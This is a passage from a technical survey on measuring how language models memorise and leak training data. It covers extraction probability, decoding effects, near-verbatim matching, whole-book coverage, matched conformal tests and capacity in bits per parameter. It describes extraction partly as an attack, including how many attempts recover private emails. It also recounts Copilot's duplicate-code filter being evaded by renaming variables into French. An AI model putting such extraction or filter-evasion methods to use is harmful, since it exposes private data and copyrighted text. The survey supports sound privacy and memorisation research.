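where $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the tokens of the suffix. No sampling is necessary to compute this. The researcher feeds in the whole sequence once, reads off the probability that the model gave to each correct token, and multiplies. The probabilities have to reflect the decoding rule. Hayes and colleagues mostly used top-$k$ sampling with $k=40$, which discards all but the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescales the rest. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the one in $k$-eidetic.) If even one correct token falls outside the top 40, $p$ is zero.

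The chance that $n$ independent attempts produce the suffix at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them fail. To reach a chance of at least $q$, we need

$$n\geq\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If $p = 0.01$, it takes 100 attempts on average to produce the suffix once, but 100 attempts produce it at least once only about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, the formula gives $\log 0.05/\log 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so we need 299 attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed. They call the measure $(n,p)$-discoverable extraction, where their $p$ is the required chance, which we write as $q$.

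They then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With top-$k$ sampling and no limit on attempts, the rate levelled off at 9.04%. For Pythia 12B the two rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. A greedy test can also exaggerate how much training data an ordinary user would see. If we count an email only when it has at least a 50% chance of being generated, sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate.

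Greedy decoding and sampling can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling for every number of attempts compared, with the required probability of extraction held fixed. A small difference in greedy rates alone may therefore not show which model reproduces more of its training data.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend values for $n$ and $q$. A thief who can check whether a credit card number works may be satisfied with one success in a thousand attempts, while a service that limits its users to ten attempts faces a much lower risk. A researcher studying what the model stores has less reason to care about the number of attempts and can work with $p$ directly. Cooper and colleagues, for example, counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%. Reaching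 even 0.1% requires the model to give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%.

A very small $p$ can be evidence of memorisation if comparable unseen text has a lower $p$, but it is of no use to an attacker. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculate that a sequence with $p=10^{-21}$ would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of being produced. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take almost seven times the age of the universe. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for sequences that pass a matched comparison with unseen text and that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

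The formula for attempts does not depend on the type of model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that recover the missing tokens over several sampling steps. For these models, $p$ is the product of the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where it appears.

### How the settings change the measured rate

Two measurements of the same model can differ by a factor of ten because the researchers chose different settings. The table lists some reported differences.

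| What changed | Rate before and after | Model and test data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix length, from 50 to 450 tokens | 33% → 65% | GPT-Neo 6B, mixed text | Carlini and colleagues (2022) |
| Suffix length, from 10 to 50 tokens | 7.54% → 0.74% | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | Cooper and colleagues (2026) |
| Repeated 50-token strings removed before training | 3.6% → 1.2% | Models with 1.5 billion parameters, web pages repeated fewer than 35 times | Carlini and colleagues (2022) |
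| Decoding, from greedy to unlimited sampling | 1.3% → 9.04% | Pythia 2.8B, Enron emails | Hayes and colleagues |
| Accepted match, from the original suffix to any text in the training data | 15.8% → 32.6% | GPT-Neo, text repeated 100 times | Carlini and colleagues (2022) |

A longer prefix narrows down which passage the model has to continue. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that placing other text before the prefix changed the results less when the prefix was long. One failure with a 50-token prefix is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored the passage. A longer prefix also reveals more of the passage, and some measures of memorised information account for this.

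A model reproduces long suffixes less often than short ones mostly because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.95, it produces a 10-token suffix about 60% of the time and a 50-token suffix about 8% of the time. Short suffixes are also easier to guess. With 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 completed unseen Wikipedia passages about a quarter as often as passages from its training data.

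Repetition raises the extraction rate, although it lowers the counterfactual score. Carlini and colleagues found that the extraction rate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model parameters. Removing duplicates before training lowered the rate for text with up to about 100 copies, but not for text with more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filtering missed some near-copies.

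Their high percentages, including the 65% in the table, partly reflect how they chose the test sequences. To study repetition, they took equal numbers of sequences at each level of repetition, so heavily repeated text was far more common in the sample than in the training data. When they sampled uniformly at random, the six-billion-parameter model completed about 7% of 1,000-token sequences when given all but the last 50 tokens. GPT-2 XL, which had trained on a different collection, completed 2%. From these tests they estimated that at least 1% of the training data was extractable from the larger model but not from GPT-2 XL.

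The content of the sequences can also distort a trend, so a memorisation rate that falls where it should rise is a good reason to look at the examples. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, a family of models that fill in missing tokens, and counted a sequence as memorised if the model restored every missing token. Sequences with 138 to 158 copies were memorised more often than sequences with 159 to 196 copies, by more than chance could explain. The researchers read the sequences and found that most of those in the first group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

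Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, looked for this kind of effect directly. He estimated each text's complexity from the number of dimensions its tokens occupy inside another language model. A website's privacy policy scored about 2 and a description of an African lake about 9. Among texts with fewer than ten copies, GPT-Neo models of all sizes reproduced the simpler ones more often. However, Arnold counted only exact copies, and a privacy policy probably has many near-copies on the web. Simple text is also easier to predict without having seen it, so the result does not show that models store simple text more readily.

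The decoding rule matters less if the researcher wants only the single most probable output. Carlini and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations at each step and picks the most probable at the end. With 100 candidates, it raised the rate by just under two percentage points on average. Most of the gap that Hayes and colleagues found therefore seems to come from allowing many attempts, though the two teams used different models and texts.

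### Matches that are nearly exact

An exact-match test misses a copy if the model changes one comma. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) argue in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that this makes the standard test far too strict. They built a filter that checks each token before the model produces it and blocks any that would complete a string from the training data, so the model can't produce a long exact copy. The models still produced text that a reader would take for a copy, with a spelling mistake, different spacing or "&" in place of "and".

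The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. The filter stopped the output when they asked for a well-known function for computing inverse square roots. But when they gave the variables French names in the prompt, Copilot wrote out the function with those names. An exact-match test would have found no memorisation in that output.

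To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues scored each output against the true suffix with BLEU and accepted any score above 0.75. This found up to twice as many memorised sequences as exact matching. But they chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that the rule probably both overcounts and undercounts. A person might not call every accepted output a copy, and a translated or restyled copy may score too low to be accepted.

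Loose matching can produce false positives in two ways. A model that has learned the template of a company announcement may get every word right except the company's name and the price, and a loose match would accept the output although the model has none of the specific information. Loose matching also accepts many more outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 2.5 million sequences differ from a given 50-token suffix in exactly one token. A model that never saw the text is more likely to produce one of these than the original, so a looser rule needs to be checked again on unseen text.

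The probability is also hard to compute because so many outputs are acceptable. Hayes and colleagues define a near-verbatim version of their measure that adds up the probabilities of all suffixes within a chosen distance of the true one, and note that this can take a great deal of computation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reduces the computation by using a modified beam search to find likely candidates. This gives a lower bound on the true probability, because the search can miss some acceptable suffixes.

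### Coverage of a whole document

Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a specific book a model has stored, which an extraction rate over thousands of sampled sequences does not show. They moved a window through the book's text in steps of 10 characters. Each window contains 100 tokens, split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 windows. For each window, they computed the probability $p$ of the suffix given the prefix.

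Coverage is the share of the document's characters that fall within at least one suffix with a probability above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{L}\,\Big|\bigcup_{s:\,p(s)>\tau}\mathrm{span}(s)\Big|$$

Here $L$ is the length of the document in characters and $\mathrm{span}(s)$ is the set of characters in suffix $s$. Taking the union prevents double counting. Suppose an essay has 10,000 characters, and the only suffixes above the threshold are characters 3,001 to 3,200 and characters 3,101 to 3,300. Together they cover 300 distinct characters, so the coverage is 3%.

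The windows overlap heavily because researchers usually don't know how the developer divided the text for training, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another. Each character therefore falls in many windows, and the best one determines whether it counts. This makes coverage a good way to find memorised regions, but we can't compare it directly with a rate from randomly placed windows.

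Coverage depends on both the threshold and the kind of match. Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that 12.3% of one novel could be reproduced within 100,000 attempts with exact matching, and 18.7% with up to five token edits allowed. Coverage of 60% means the model can complete passages making up 60% of the document when given the 50 tokens that precede each one in the text. A person without the book may recover much less, although the 2025 study regenerated nearly all of one novel from its first few words.

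## Ruling out text the model could have predicted

When a language model completes a training passage, it may have stored the passage, or the rest of the passage may have been easy to predict. A prefix test counts both cases as extraction. Some researchers have concluded that a model's output is weak evidence of memorisation. Others try to separate the two cases by running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data.

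### The case against output as evidence

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can generate a training string without having memorised it. One of their examples is a training text in which a request for $2^{100}$ is followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic might produce this answer without having seen the calculation, but a prefix test would count the answer as extracted. Limiting the length of the prompt, or allowing only the true prefix, does not solve this problem.

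They also trained models on web text cut into 64-token sequences, with duplicates removed. With very small training sets, the models completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training sets grew, the share they completed fell, then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the share for 10,000 test sequences. Morris and colleagues concluded that generalisation explained all the successful extractions from large training sets without duplicates.

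Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed the text from the training data instead. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. It produced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. They deleted all exact copies of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted every 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

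In a further experiment, they taught models to complete texts too recent to have been in the original training data. They fine-tuned each model on many garbled copies of a text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete one text word for word from copies in which random tokens replaced about half of the text's tokens.

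### Near-duplicates count as training text

Cooper and colleagues respond to both papers in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026). They object that neither team removed near-duplicates of training data from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that trained on a software licence dated 2012 has in effect seen the same licence dated 2013. They therefore count a sequence $s$ as a member of the training data $D$ if $D$ contains a sequence of the same length that is close enough to it:

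$$\mathrm{member}_\varepsilon(s)=1\quad\text{if some } y\in D \text{ has } d(y,s)\leq\varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is a measure of difference, such as the number of token edits, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the researcher accepts. With $\varepsilon=0$, only exact copies count. A sequence is unseen only if the training data contain nothing within $\varepsilon$ of it, which is stricter than leaving out only the sequence itself.

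Liu and colleagues' own results support this objection. They searched the training data for a few randomly chosen sequences that the retrained model could still complete, and found near-duplicates of all of them. The fall from 40% to 1% also suggests that most of these completions depended on overlapping text elsewhere in the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with another model, reports that many of the sequences the original model completed were licences and other boilerplate. Such text is likely to have many near-copies.

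The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Liu and colleagues use "extraction" only for completions shown to be in the training data, and they mainly criticise definitions that use shared strings to decide what counts as training data. But near-duplicates do not resolve the objection about predictable text, because the sequences that remained after the strictest filter included counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having stored that passage.

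Cooper and colleagues argue that a claim of memorisation only makes sense relative to a particular extraction procedure and a baseline of predictability, so researchers should measure the baseline. Morris and colleagues did something similar by comparing training and test sequences. For their largest training sets, one procedure, greedy completion of 32 tokens, extracted training sequences no more often than test sequences. Extraction clearly revealed memorisation in their models with small training sets, so the result does not show that it can never do so.

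### The matched comparison

A matched comparison applies the same procedure to training passages and to comparable unseen passages, which serve as controls. The model cannot have memorised the controls, so its success on them shows how well it can do through general ability alone.

Cooper and colleagues compared training passages with unseen ones, using prompts that tell a model to repeat a passage. A version of OLMo 2 32B trained to follow instructions reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, but also 70.6% of 3,000 unseen passages, so its success on the training passages was no evidence of memorisation.

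Less obvious procedures can fail in the same way. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's saying, but success with this method does not establish that it did.

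### The conformal test

The comparison needs a rule for deciding when a training passage has scored high enough. Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical test based on ranks that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the score. The score could be the probability of the true suffix given its prefix.
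2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$, the chance of labelling an unseen passage as memorised.
3. Collect $N$ unseen controls by the same rule as the passages to be tested, with the same source, format and length.
4. Score the controls and rank them from highest to lowest.
5. Work out $K=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The $K$-th highest control score is the threshold.
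6. Label a passage as memorised only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

Suppose we have 99 controls and accept a false-positive rate of 5%. Then $K=0.05\times100=5$, so to pass, a passage must score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control. If the five highest control scores are 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, a passage scoring 0.03 passes and one scoring 0.02 does not.

We can also express the result as a p-value:

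$$\hat{p}(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

Four controls score at least 0.03, so that passage has a p-value of $(1+4)/100=0.05$ and just passes. Five controls score at least 0.02, which gives $(1+5)/100=0.06$.

If the model never saw the passage, and we selected it in the same way as the controls, then it is one of 100 comparable passages and is equally likely to hold any rank. Its chance of ranking in the top five, and so of being a false positive, is therefore 5%. Ties can only make a false positive less likely.

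The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 1%. A rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 controls, because with only 99, $K$ would be zero and no passage could pass.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of controls we might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for how the actual rate varies between sets when the draws are independent. With 99 controls and $K=5$, the rate is between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of sets. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the range is 0.03% to 0.2%.

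The guarantee applies to each passage separately. If we tested 1,000 unseen passages at a 5% false positive rate, we should expect to wrongly flag about 50 as memorised. A researcher who wants a reliable list of memorised passages needs a lower rate or a correction for testing many passages.

### Wikipedia passages of different lengths

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and generated the continuation with greedy decoding.

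| Suffix length | Training passages completed | False-positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

If the controls are a fair match, the model would have predicted roughly a quarter of the 10-token suffixes it got right, even without having seen those passages. The test cannot identify which ones, and a passage can be both memorised and predictable.

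With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only one control. The test counts the passage under test along with the controls, which gives $2/5001$, or 0.04%. This is an overestimate because the completed control turned out to contain text from before 2024.

Cooper and colleagues instead scored each suffix by its probability, which let them set a threshold for each length that kept the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. The threshold was 0.95 for a 10-token suffix, or an average of about 99.5% per token. For a 50-token suffix it was only $8.9\times10^{-6}$, or about 79% per token, because the model almost never gave an unseen passage of that length a probability that high.

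Subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold gives an estimate of the share the model had memorised, which was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The greedy rate, however, was ten times higher for the short suffixes. Completing a short suffix is therefore weaker evidence that the model memorised the passage than completing a long one.

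### Thresholds for a whole book

The conformal test does not suit a single book. The overlapping windows used to measure coverage share most of their text, so they are not independent samples and we cannot calculate a false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues instead conducted what they call a census, scoring every window in a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and every window in a book the same author published after training ended.

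The researchers first removed any quotations from older works from the later book. For example, the later book used as the control for *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They then set the threshold at the highest suffix probability in the remaining text, rounded up to a power of ten, and calculated the older book's coverage at that threshold.

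| Book in the training data | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In a fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one window exceeded the threshold, so the method does not label every book in the training data as memorised.

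The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was $10^{-21}$, which corresponds to an average probability of about 38% for each of the 50 correct tokens. No window of the author's own prose in the later book exceeded this threshold.

The census still provides weaker guarantees than the conformal test. Its threshold depends on the single most predictable window in one control book, and a longer book would have more chances to contain a high-scoring window. However, raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 removes only 3 to 13 percentage points (last column of the table), so most of the result does not depend on the exact threshold.

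### Memorised and extractable

Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A suffix needs a probability of about $3\times10^{-5}$ to have a 95% chance of being extracted in that many attempts, which is 16 orders of magnitude above the threshold for memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues therefore define extractable memorisation by two conditions. For a fixed procedure, a budget of $n$ attempts and an accepted chance of failure $\delta$, a sequence is extractably memorised if:

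1. its score exceeds the threshold from a matched comparison, and
2. the procedure produces it within $n$ attempts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A correct answer to a sum may meet the second condition but not the first, because the model answers unseen sums just as well. Most of *The Da Vinci Code* meets only the first. The limit of 100,000 samples is illustrative, and a different decoding method that uses similar compute would also count. A modified beam search, for instance, can find some low-probability sequences using about as much compute as 20 samples.

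A developer worried about leaks needs both conditions, but an interpretability researcher who wants to know where a model stores a passage needs only the first.

### A cheaper test based on the prefix

A matched comparison requires unseen text of the same kind, which can be hard to find. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a test that needs neither unseen text nor a second model. The test compares how probable a suffix is after its own prefix with how probable it is after other prefixes. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" even if it doesn't remember the sentence, because that name is common everywhere.

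They call a suffix $s$ with prefix $p$ memorised if it meets two conditions:

$$P(s\mid p)>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>r$$

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix. Tiwari and colleagues set $m$ at 1% for 4-token suffixes and 0.01% for 50-token suffixes. The second requires the suffix to be much more likely after its own prefix than in general. They estimate $P(s)$ by averaging the suffix's probability over 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. They set the cutoff $r$ separately for each model, as the average ratio for a set of suffixes that are easy for language models to predict.

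Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.4 after its true prefix. If the name's average probability after random prefixes is 0.1, the ratio is 4 and the name is probably common. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 4,000, so the prediction depends heavily on the true prefix.

Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to the Llama and OPT model families. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The failure rate was highest for 4-token names of people, places and organisations. About 40% failed even in a set of 50-token suffixes from sequences that each occurred only once in the training data.

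They also compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation, which requires retraining without the sequence. The correlation was 0.71 for 50 passages and a model with 124 million parameters. That is fairly strong for a measure that takes so little compute, but it leaves about half the variation unexplained, and 50 passages is a small sample. They recommend using the ratio to rank passages rather than as a direct substitute for the counterfactual score.

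The ratio measures something different from the matched comparison. It detects suffixes that are common in general, but a suffix can be rare in general and still easy to predict from its prefix. For example, a model will almost never write the 31 digits of $2^{100}$ after a random piece of web text, but it may write them when asked for $2^{100}$ because it can calculate them. The ratio would then be enormous, and the answer would be classified as memorised unless the cutoff was high enough to exclude such cases.

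The test can also make the opposite error and classify memorised text as common. A model may have stored a slogan or a licence so thoroughly that it produces the text after many different prefixes, which raises $P(s)$ and lowers the ratio. The model may therefore have stored some of the sequences counted in the 55–90% figure.

The cutoff $r$ is another weakness because it is an average over easy suffixes, so some of them will normally exceed it. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The estimate of $P(s)$ is also worth checking. They report a ratio of 3.0 for a passage ending in the name of the prosecutor Leon Jaworski. If that passage met the 1% condition, the model would have to give his name a probability of at least 0.3% after random web text, which seems far too high.

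The method also assumes that the random prefixes resemble the model's training data. Tiwari and colleagues therefore tested only base models, and warn that further training to follow instructions could bias the estimate. The ratio is most useful for removing common names and phrases from a large set of candidates before testing the rest more carefully.

### When the controls are wrong

A matched comparison depends on controls that were not in the training data and are comparable to the text being tested. If either condition fails, the result tends to be biased in a predictable direction.

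If some controls are really training text, the threshold is likely to be too high and the test will miss memorised passages. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the training cutoff. Removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%. At that rate, the highest-scoring control alone determines the threshold, so even one contaminated passage can have a large effect. Researchers should therefore read the highest-scoring controls and search for earlier copies of them, even if the controls were published after the cutoff.

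If the controls are unseen but harder to predict than the training passages, the threshold will be too low and the test will label too many passages as memorised. This error is more serious for anyone who wants to claim memorisation, and it is harder to notice. For example, Wikipedia entries from 2024 may mention people and events the model has never read about, so some of the difference between them and older entries could reflect unfamiliar subjects rather than memorised passages. One possible check is to repeat the test using only controls about subjects already well known before the cutoff.

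Sometimes no closely matched control text exists. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of most language models, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader set of controls in such cases, for example other unseen mysteries or a wide range of English prose, and wording the claim to match. If the controls are mysteries, passing the test shows that a passage is more probable than unseen mysteries in general, which is weaker than showing that it is more probable than an unseen Holmes story would be. Researchers can also apply the highest threshold found for any comparable book as a precaution.

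A passage that fails the test may still be memorised. A different prompt might have produced it, or its score might be high for that passage but still lower than the scores of the most predictable controls. Top-40 sampling can also cause the test to miss memorisation, because a single token outside the 40 most likely reduces the probability of the whole suffix to zero. Morris and colleagues give direct evidence that extraction can miss memorisation. For some of their models, membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the extraction rate was zero.

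Interpretability researchers sometimes need examples that the model has not memorised. Training passages that failed the test are a poor choice, because some of them may be memorised. Unseen passages to which the model gives probabilities similar to those of memorised passages would be better, since the model can predict them but cannot have stored them. Few such passages will exist for long suffixes, so the researcher may have to use shorter suffixes or search a much larger set of unseen text.

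## Counting memorised information in bits

Researchers count memorised information in bits to measure how much of a passage a model has stored and how much training data it can hold in total. A matched comparison gives only a yes or no answer on whether the model memorised each passage.

The method relies on the fact that a compression program can use a language model's predictions to encode a text, with short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. If the model gives the text a probability of $p$, the encoded version takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, and the total for the text is the sum over its tokens.

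Most software reports the average loss per token in natural logarithms. To get the total for a passage in bits, we multiply by the number of tokens and divide by 0.693. An average loss of 2.0 on a 64-token passage is therefore about 185 bits. For comparing two models, the total for the passage is safer than the average per token, because the models may divide the same text into different tokens.

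### From mutual information to a usable estimate

Morris and colleagues start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the training data, $\hat\Theta$ the trained model and $H$ the entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe something. The information that the model contains about the data is

$$I(X;\hat\Theta)=H(X)-H(X\mid\hat\Theta)$$

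This quantity includes grammar, common facts and everything else that the training data share with other text. To remove these, the researchers assume that we already know $\Theta$, the general process that produces such data:

$$\mathrm{mem}_U=H(X\mid\Theta)-H(X\mid\Theta,\hat\Theta)$$

The first term is the number of bits we need to describe the data if we know only the general patterns. The second is the number we need if we also have the trained model. The difference is unintended memorisation, and the rest of the mutual information counts as generalisation. In the thought experiment about the German paragraph, $\Theta$ corresponds to knowing German. Brown and colleagues proposed this statistical version in 2021, and Morris and colleagues credit them for it.

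But entropy is an average over all the data sets and models that might have occurred, and a researcher usually has one model and one text. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given text. For a text $x$, a reference model $\theta$ and a trained model $\hat\theta$, the definition becomes

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x)=K(x\mid\theta)-K(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta)$$

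where $K(x\mid\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ with the help of $\theta$.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so one more substitution is necessary. The researchers estimate the first term by the cost of the text under the reference model, and the second by its cost under whichever of the two models predicts it better. This gives

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x)\approx\max\big(0,\;-\log_2 p_\theta(x)+\log_2 p_{\hat\theta}(x)\big)$$

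Suppose a text takes 120 bits to encode under the reference model and 40 bits under the trained model. The trained model needs 80 fewer bits, so the text has 80 bits of unintended memorisation. Because the text still takes 40 bits under the trained model, someone trying to extract it by random sampling would produce it about once in $2^{40}$ attempts, or once in a trillion.

Using code length under a model in place of the length of the shortest description can make the memorisation estimate too high or too low. Apart from a fixed overhead, a text's code length is only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description, and the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the difference between the true lengths. For example, a short program can output the first 1,000 digits of $\pi$, but a reference model that can't calculate them would need about 3,300 bits to encode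 them. If a trained model had memorised the digits, the estimate would be almost 3,300 bits of memorisation. By the Kolmogorov definition, the correct number is at most the length of the short program.

### When the trained model is the worse predictor

If the text takes 120 bits to encode under the reference model and 150 under the trained model, the difference is −30 bits. But memorisation cannot be negative, because having an extra model cannot make a text harder to describe. We would ignore the trained model and use the reference, so the second term is also 120 and the score is zero.

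A model can score zero on a string and still have stored information about it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, fine-tuned language models on random strings that each contain exactly 704 bits. Before fine-tuning, one of the models needed an average of 1,165 bits per string, because it had trained on Wikipedia text and confidently predicted the wrong tokens. If fine-tuning reduced the number of bits needed for a string to 800, the model would have learned a lot about that string, but its score would still be zero because 800 is more than 704. When the data set was several times larger than the trained parameters could hold, the model sometimes still needed more than 704 bits for every string, so the total score was zero. The number of bits needed before and after training is therefore worth reporting along with the score.

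Replacing negative values with zero can also make a model appear to have memorised text when it hasn't. Suppose a trained model has memorised nothing, but uses five fewer bits than the reference to encode each text in one half of the set and five more for each text in the other half. The differences average zero, but replacing the negative ones with zero raises the average score to 2.5 bits, or 2.5 million bits over a million texts. Scoring unseen texts in the same way reveals the error. Tan and colleagues did this with 1,024 unseen random strings, and the average score never exceeded 0.25 bits per string.

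### How much a model can hold

Random strings are useful for measuring capacity because we know the exact distribution they come from. Morris and colleagues drew every token independently from 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so each token contains 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens contains 704. The strings have no patterns to learn, so learning one doesn't help to predict another. If a training string can be encoded in fewer than 704 bits using the trained model, the model must have stored the difference.

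The researchers trained GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch, for a million steps each, on data sets of increasing size. A model stored nearly all of a small data set. As the data sets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off, and the researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of the strings.

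The models stored 3.51 bits per parameter when trained in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number, and 3.83 bits in float32, which uses 32. Doubling the number of bits used for each parameter raised the capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower limits, since the models might store more with a better training procedure.

The units need checking before anyone reuses these results. One figure caption gives the capacity of a model with 6.86 million parameters as 23.9 "MB". If this meant megabytes, the capacity would be almost 28 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit parameter can contain. Megabits would give 3.48, which agrees with the other results. Elsewhere, the paper reports about 3.6 million bits for a model described as having 8 million parameters. That would be only 0.45 bits per parameter, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

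### Other estimates of capacity

Later experiments have produced estimates from about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-string experiment by fine-tuning all the parameters of a small language model. They also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. Song and Ye measured how many random labels small models could learn in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random sequences of 100 binary digits in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026).

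Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies made up of names, attributes and values, and estimated how many bits of this information the models had learned. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) gives Allen-Zhu and Li's result as about 2 bits per parameter.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.51 to 3.83 |
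| Tan and colleagues, all parameters | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random strings of 64 tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of 100 binary digits | 0.5 to 1 |

Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate measures how much factual knowledge a model can store, whereas the 3.6-bit figure measures how much random data it can memorise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless describes the second as a refinement of the first. A model can learn where somebody was born without storing the sentence that mentions it. A random string contains no such fact, so the model has to store the exact tokens.

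Some of the variation comes from training length. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, a fully fine-tuned model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 1 bit per parameter after training on each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000 times. A low estimate may only mean that training stopped too early. Researchers can check by training for twice as long and measuring how much the estimate rises.

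The counting rule also affects the estimate. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised, and credited the model with all 100 bits, once the model predicted 90% of the digits correctly. But it takes about 44 bits to specify which ten digits are wrong, so a sequence that only just passes may account for only about 56 stored bits. The rule also undercounts, because a sequence at 85% accuracy adds nothing to the total although the model has stored part of it.

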